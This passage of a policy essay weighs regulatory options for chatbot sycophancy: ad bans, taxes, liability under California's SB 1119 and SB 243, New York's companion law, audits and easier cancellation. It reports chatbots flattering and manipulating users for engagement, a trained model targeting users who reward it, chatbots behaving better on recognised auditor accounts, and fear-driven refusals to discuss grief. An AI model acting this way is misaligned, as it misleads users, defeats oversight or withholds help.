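| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | Design that causes serious harm |
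| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned | Design and sales practices |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Design |

### Changing what a company is paid for

The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors. Ji and colleagues note that Senator Edward Markey, who introduced the bill, also questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. The ban would change little at OpenAI, which began its American ad test with adults only. A company could also obey the ban and still have its chatbot flatter teenagers in the hope that they will subscribe later.

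California chose a narrower limit in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) bars companies from using personal information from children's chats to target ads at them, but allows labelled ads based on a child's age, rough location, device or interest in a product during that session. A 15-year-old who asks about running shoes could still see a shoe ad, so a longer conversation could bring in more money.

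Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from asking a child for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. This affects companion apps that sell extras. The rule covers what the chatbot does, so an app might get around it by moving the same offer to a button beside the chat.

A tax could make advertising less profitable without banning it. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, where naive users trust ads too much, a proportional tax on advertising revenue can leave users better off. The best outcome a government could achieve still includes some ads, because ads also help people find products that suit them. To reach that outcome, the government would need taxes and subsidies that vary with the amount of advertising. If ads were purely deceptive, a ban would be better.

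The harm in that model is needless buying, so it doesn't show that a tax would reduce flattery. The earlier invented example gives a rough idea of how it might. Ads bring in 3 cents a message and each answer costs 2 cents. A 10% tax on ad revenue would cut the profit on each message from 1 cent to 0.7 cents, and would cut the lifetime gain from 10% more messages from $3 to $2.10. A tax of one third would remove the gain, but it would also remove any profit from showing ads to free users.

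The company might then cut its free service, or try harder to turn free users into subscribers, which could bring the flattery back. It might also replace ads with commissions on bookings and purchases. Commissions could escape a badly drafted tax and would give the company more reason to steer users.

Zoë Hitzig, the economist who resigned from OpenAI over its ads, proposed that business customers subsidise free access instead, according to The Decoder. This looks affordable at present. Business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter, or over $20 billion a year at that rate, so a surcharge of less than 10% would replace the $2 billion a year that ads were bringing in before the holidays. But a company that added the surcharge alone could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so the idea would probably need a law that applied to all chatbot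 companies.

The subsidy would remove the pressure that comes from ads but not the pressure to grow, which led OpenAI to pursue daily users before ChatGPT had ads.

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* calls for governments to invest in Public AI, meaning models that public agencies build and offer to everyone under public oversight. An agency would not need to sell ads or subscriptions, but it would still have a reason to flatter users if its budget depended on how many people used its model.

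### Making harm expensive

Liability makes harm more costly for a company, however it earns its money. Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

These penalties are large compared with what a company might earn from flattery. In the invented example, flattery that raised both use and retention added at most $20 to a user's lifetime value. A $5,000 penalty would outweigh that gain if the company expected to pay it for more than one in 250 affected children.

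Families can also sue over some violations, but only for actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The companion chatbot law that California passed a year earlier is more generous to people who sue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), anyone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 for it.

States can also use general consumer law, which protects adults too. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

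Liability is better suited to severe harms, such as a suicide, than to everyday flattery. Someone whose chatbot praised a bad business plan would have to show that the praise, rather than the market or their own optimism, caused the loss. Small harms may never reach court, even when they affect many people. A company that fears large penalties may also make its chatbot refuse to discuss bereavement or family quarrels.

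### Changing what the company measures

An early version of SB 243 would have regulated engagement directly by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It would also have required regular independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025.

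The law that passed includes neither duty. CalMatters (2025) reports that an industry group dropped its opposition after changes to the bill, while child-safety advocates turned against it. James Steyer, head of the children's group Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

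The rule on engagement would have been difficult to enforce, because almost any improvement to a chatbot, such as better answers, encourages use. A regulator would need a company's own test results to tell whether the company had increased use by helping people or by making them dependent.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and make money from engagement. The companies have to answer but don't have to change anything. The FTC can use what it learns to decide whom to investigate.

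In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces their requests. They asked companies to separate decisions about model safety from efforts to increase revenue, make named executives responsible for sycophancy, and judge staff and leaders on safety, not only on growth or revenue. The letter has no legal force of its own, but its requests apply to subscriptions and usage charges as much as to advertising.

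A company could appear to comply without changing much. For example, its safety team may have no revenue targets but still depend for its budget on managers who do. Georgetown Law's list of open questions suggests several things an outsider should check, including whether executives' pay depends on user growth, revenue per user or daily messages, and whether the company has studied how giving a chatbot a longer memory affects subscriptions.

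Companies could also choose better goals than getting users to return. They might ask users a month later whether the chatbot's advice turned out well, or whether they use the chatbot more than they would like. This would help most under subscriptions, where a company can mistake dependence for success because many users renew.

A limit on sycophancy needs a fixed baseline too. Suppose a company blocks any update that raises the share of flattering answers by more than two percentage points over the previous version. Five updates could each pass and together raise the share by ten points. Comparing every update with the same early version would prevent this.

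### Changing how the chatbot behaves

SB 1119 is unusual because it mentions flattery. From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. The law can also apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

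By default, companions must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications to children. Children get at most an hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The time limits reduce what a company can earn from long conversations if it sells advertising or charges by usage, but they save it money if it charges a flat fee.

A June 2026 draft defined sycophancy to include validation "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and prohibited it when it was likely to undermine the user's ability to make their own decisions. To prove a violation, prosecutors would probably have needed the company's records. The final wording is easier to enforce from a transcript but narrower. It may not cover a chatbot that tells a girl she was right to cut off a friend, because the chatbot may be validating her without praising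 her.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards users the company knows to be minors, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break. New California laws usually take effect on 1 January, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, so the old duties may end six months before the stricter ones begin.

New York's law on minors takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits a dozen companion features for users under 18. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists pretending to be human and building emotional dependency among them, and gives the maximum penalty as $25,000. The state can also ask a court to shut the chatbot down. Companies will have to check users' ages, and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that they must offer a method that doesn't require government identification.

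In Europe the rules cover adults as well, but only for serious harm. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, materially change their behaviour, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably not apply to a chatbot that overpraises short stories. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would have been about $900 million for OpenAI in 2025. The planned Digital Fairness Act might cover less serious cases, since it is meant to deal with addictive design, deceptive interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

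China's draft rules on human-like AI services address dependence more directly. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. A company could answer that it never aimed for dependence, and that might be true, because training can produce unintended flattery.

None of these laws directly limits training on users' approval, although this is one of the best-documented ways chatbots learn to flatter. The attorneys general came closest when they asked companies to give the people who rate answers training on sycophancy. That could improve the judgement of paid raters, but it wouldn't address the approval of ordinary users who press the thumbs-up button.

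Giving users control of their data could weaken the pressure. Hitzig proposed independent bodies with real power over how companies use data, as well as data cooperatives modelled on a Swiss system. A cooperative of ChatGPT users might let OpenAI use its members' ratings to correct mistakes but not to make the chatbot more likeable. Engineers could find it hard to separate these uses, since a user may give a single thumbs-up for both accuracy and charm.

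Limits on data can also have loopholes. SB 1119 lets companies use children's personal information from chats to provide or maintain a service the child requested. A company could argue that training its next model counts as maintenance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for a ban on using children's conversations for training, but the final law has no explicit ban.

### Showing people what they are getting

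New York's first companion law relies largely on notices. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human. They must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though they need not do so more than once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. They must also have a way to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

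SB 243 imposes a similar duty on suicide and requires companies to publish details of how they meet it. Starting in July 2027, companies must also send the state annual reports on the subject. They only have to tell adults that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human.

These notices probably do little about flattery. In the experiments on personal conflicts, a flattering reply swayed people just as much whether they thought an AI or a person had written it. Also, someone who depends on a short chat every evening will never see the three-hour reminder.

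Companies may be able to avoid New York's notices because the law applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A company could stop its companion from asking such questions, argue that the law no longer applied, and keep flattering users. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition is also uncertain, especially for general-purpose chatbots.

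New York can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties, or about $5.5 million a year. That could ruin a small companion app, but it is about 0.01% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

Labels on ads are more useful, at least against steering. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an AI less when it labelled a product they had asked about as an ad. A company that needs its users' trust therefore has reason both to show fewer ads and to make the labels hard to notice.

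Users would need published tests of the chatbot itself to learn how much it flatters. The scripted conversations proposed earlier for testing the effect of ads would also work here. An auditor could run them on every plan and publish how often the chatbot flattered on each. At 1,600 conversations per plan, comparing five plans would take 8,000 conversations.

SB 1119 requires large companies to have an independent auditor check whether they follow the law by 2029, and every two years after that. The auditor looks at policies, safeguards and the company's own tests, but doesn't have to compare pricing plans. The public sees only a high-level summary. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably leaves out most companion apps.

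A company could cheat by recognising the auditor's accounts and making its chatbot behave better on them. Even if the company doesn't cheat, an audit can miss serious harm if the chatbot singles out the few users who reward it, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. Auditors would need accounts that imitate different kinds of users, and access to the company's records of which models it released and why.

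### Making it easier to leave

American law requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC tried to go further with a rule that would have made cancelling as easy as signing up, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025. Such rules probably matter because subscription services earn a lot from people who forget to cancel.

Easy cancellation has a less certain effect on flattery. It lets people leave sooner when they find that the chatbot misled them, but also when it compliments them less than they want. It should therefore improve chatbots for programmers, who discover mistakes quickly, but might make companion apps worse. A rule for companion apps would also have to cover the character's pleas for the user to stay, because these make a simple cancel button less useful.

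Chatbot companies know who has stopped using their service, so a law could make them pause billing after, say, two months without a message. This would stop them from earning money from forgotten subscriptions without inconveniencing active users. A company might respond by sending notifications designed to get inactive users to send one message just before the limit.

Users could also switch more easily if they could take their chat history with them. EU data-protection law already gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, though it is less clear whether that includes the chatbot's replies. A transfer may not satisfy people attached to a particular character, and a company can make the copy hard for a rival's chatbot to use.

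Users who move their chat history to a new chatbot can also end up with the same flattery there. If the woman with the café plan transfers her old conversations, the new chatbot will have evidence of what she wants to hear. She would do better to transfer the facts about her café and leave out her opinions.

Business customers can protect themselves by contract, for example by asking for sycophancy test results, notice before the model changes, and the right to leave early if the chatbot gets worse. A firm that pays $36,000 a year for 100 employees could withhold a tenth of that until it has tested the chatbot on a sample of flawed reports and counted how many it approves. This arrangement resembles outcome-based pricing and could work with subscriptions or usage charges. But only large buyers are likely to get such terms, and the supplier could make the business version less sycophantic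 without changing the consumer one.

### Would fewer ads mean less access?

If OpenAI is right that ads pay for a better free chatbot, banning them would probably affect poorer users most, since accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more of ChatGPT's ads. These users would see fewer ads but might also get a worse service.

Banning ads would take little away from ChatGPT users for now, because at an invented cost of 2 cents an answer, ads pay for only about eight answers a month per weekly user. If ad revenue rose to $20 a year per user, it would pay for about 83 a month, and a ban would be much harder to justify. A moderate cap on advertising might preserve much of that service, and in some versions of Ji and colleagues' model it leaves users better off than either a ban or unrestricted advertising.

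Cheaper computing would weaken the argument for ads, but companies would still show them. In the same model, the company responds to falling costs by improving its service and showing fewer ads on its middle plans. Total ad revenue can still rise, because better answers make the remaining ads more valuable. A government that wanted to protect free access could therefore set a cap now and review it as costs fall.

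### Warmth and free speech

Rules against flattery could also take away comfort that people want. Replika's users grieved when the company made their companions colder, and some ChatGPT users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 because he feared it could amount to a complete ban on companions for minors.

The rule on emotional support is probably the riskiest part of SB 1119 in this respect, because a company that wants to avoid lawsuits might make its chatbot change the subject whenever a lonely teenager mentions feeling sad. Some groups wanted the law to go further, including a California teachers' union that asked for a ban on programming companions to simulate affection or friendship with children. OpenAI supported the final law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*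 (Lecher, 2026).

For adults, adjustable tone may be a better answer than a ban. OpenAI already offers settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A separate setting for candour would let someone ask for a kind chatbot that still points out mistakes. Companies could make the chatbot sound blunt while it continues to agree with users, so auditors should test every setting. The default also matters, because many people never change it and validation may harm those who want it most. Charging extra for the warmest setting would give a company a new reason to encourage attachment.

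In the United States, companies could also challenge rules against flattery on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The committee's analysis of SB 1119 discusses a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court indicated that the amendment generally protects social media companies' editorial choices, even when algorithms carry them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that this protection might weaken when an AI system makes choices with little human direction. In 2025 a Florida judge rejected a free-speech defence by Character.AI and let a lawsuit over a boy's suicide go ahead, but the parties have since settled.

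The committee's staff concluded that states can regulate AI that operates on its own. They added that the bill mostly targets content that an adult probably couldn't lawfully say to a child. The second argument doesn't work for flattery, since any adult may praise a child's drawing extravagantly. A company that has written detailed instructions for its chatbot's personality could also answer the first by arguing that the chatbot expresses human choices.

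A rule on how much chatbots may praise users is easier to challenge than a time limit, because a court would have to decide how much praise each situation deserves. A law requiring audits might also face objections if it forced companies to publish opinions about their own products. But requiring companies to test their chatbots and report the results leaves them free to decide how the chatbots talk.

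### A ban on ads or an audit for everyone?

A ban on chatbot ads would be easy to check and would remove the main reason for chatbots to steer users toward sponsors. It would have much less effect on the other incentives to flatter. Ads supply about 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and Claude has none. The ban also would not stop Meta from using a flattering assistant to keep people in Instagram, where it could still show them ads outside the chat.

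A legal duty to audit chatbots for sycophancy could also cover subscriptions, usage charges and paid extras in companion apps. On its own, it would not change the incentives they create. It would work only if customers, courts or regulators acted on the results, and users who enjoy flattery might ignore them. Employers and parents would be more likely to respond, and a company would find it harder to deny knowing about a problem that an auditor had reported.

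Audits also cost money, and a start-up group opposed SB 1119 partly because of its costs for small companies. But a basic test should be affordable. If two people each rated 8,000 conversations, at five minutes per conversation and $30 an hour, their work would cost about $40,000. A small app with a single plan would pay about $8,000. Examining a company's internal records would cost far more, so a law could require that only for the largest companies and for apps that do badly on the basic test.

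For adults, if a government had to choose between banning ads and requiring regular audits, the audits would be the better start. No direct evidence shows that ads have made a chatbot more flattering, so a ban could reduce free access without reducing flattery. Regular audits that included accounts with and without ads would supply some of the missing evidence. If the chatbot's replies were more flattering on accounts with ads, the case for limiting advertising would be much stronger.
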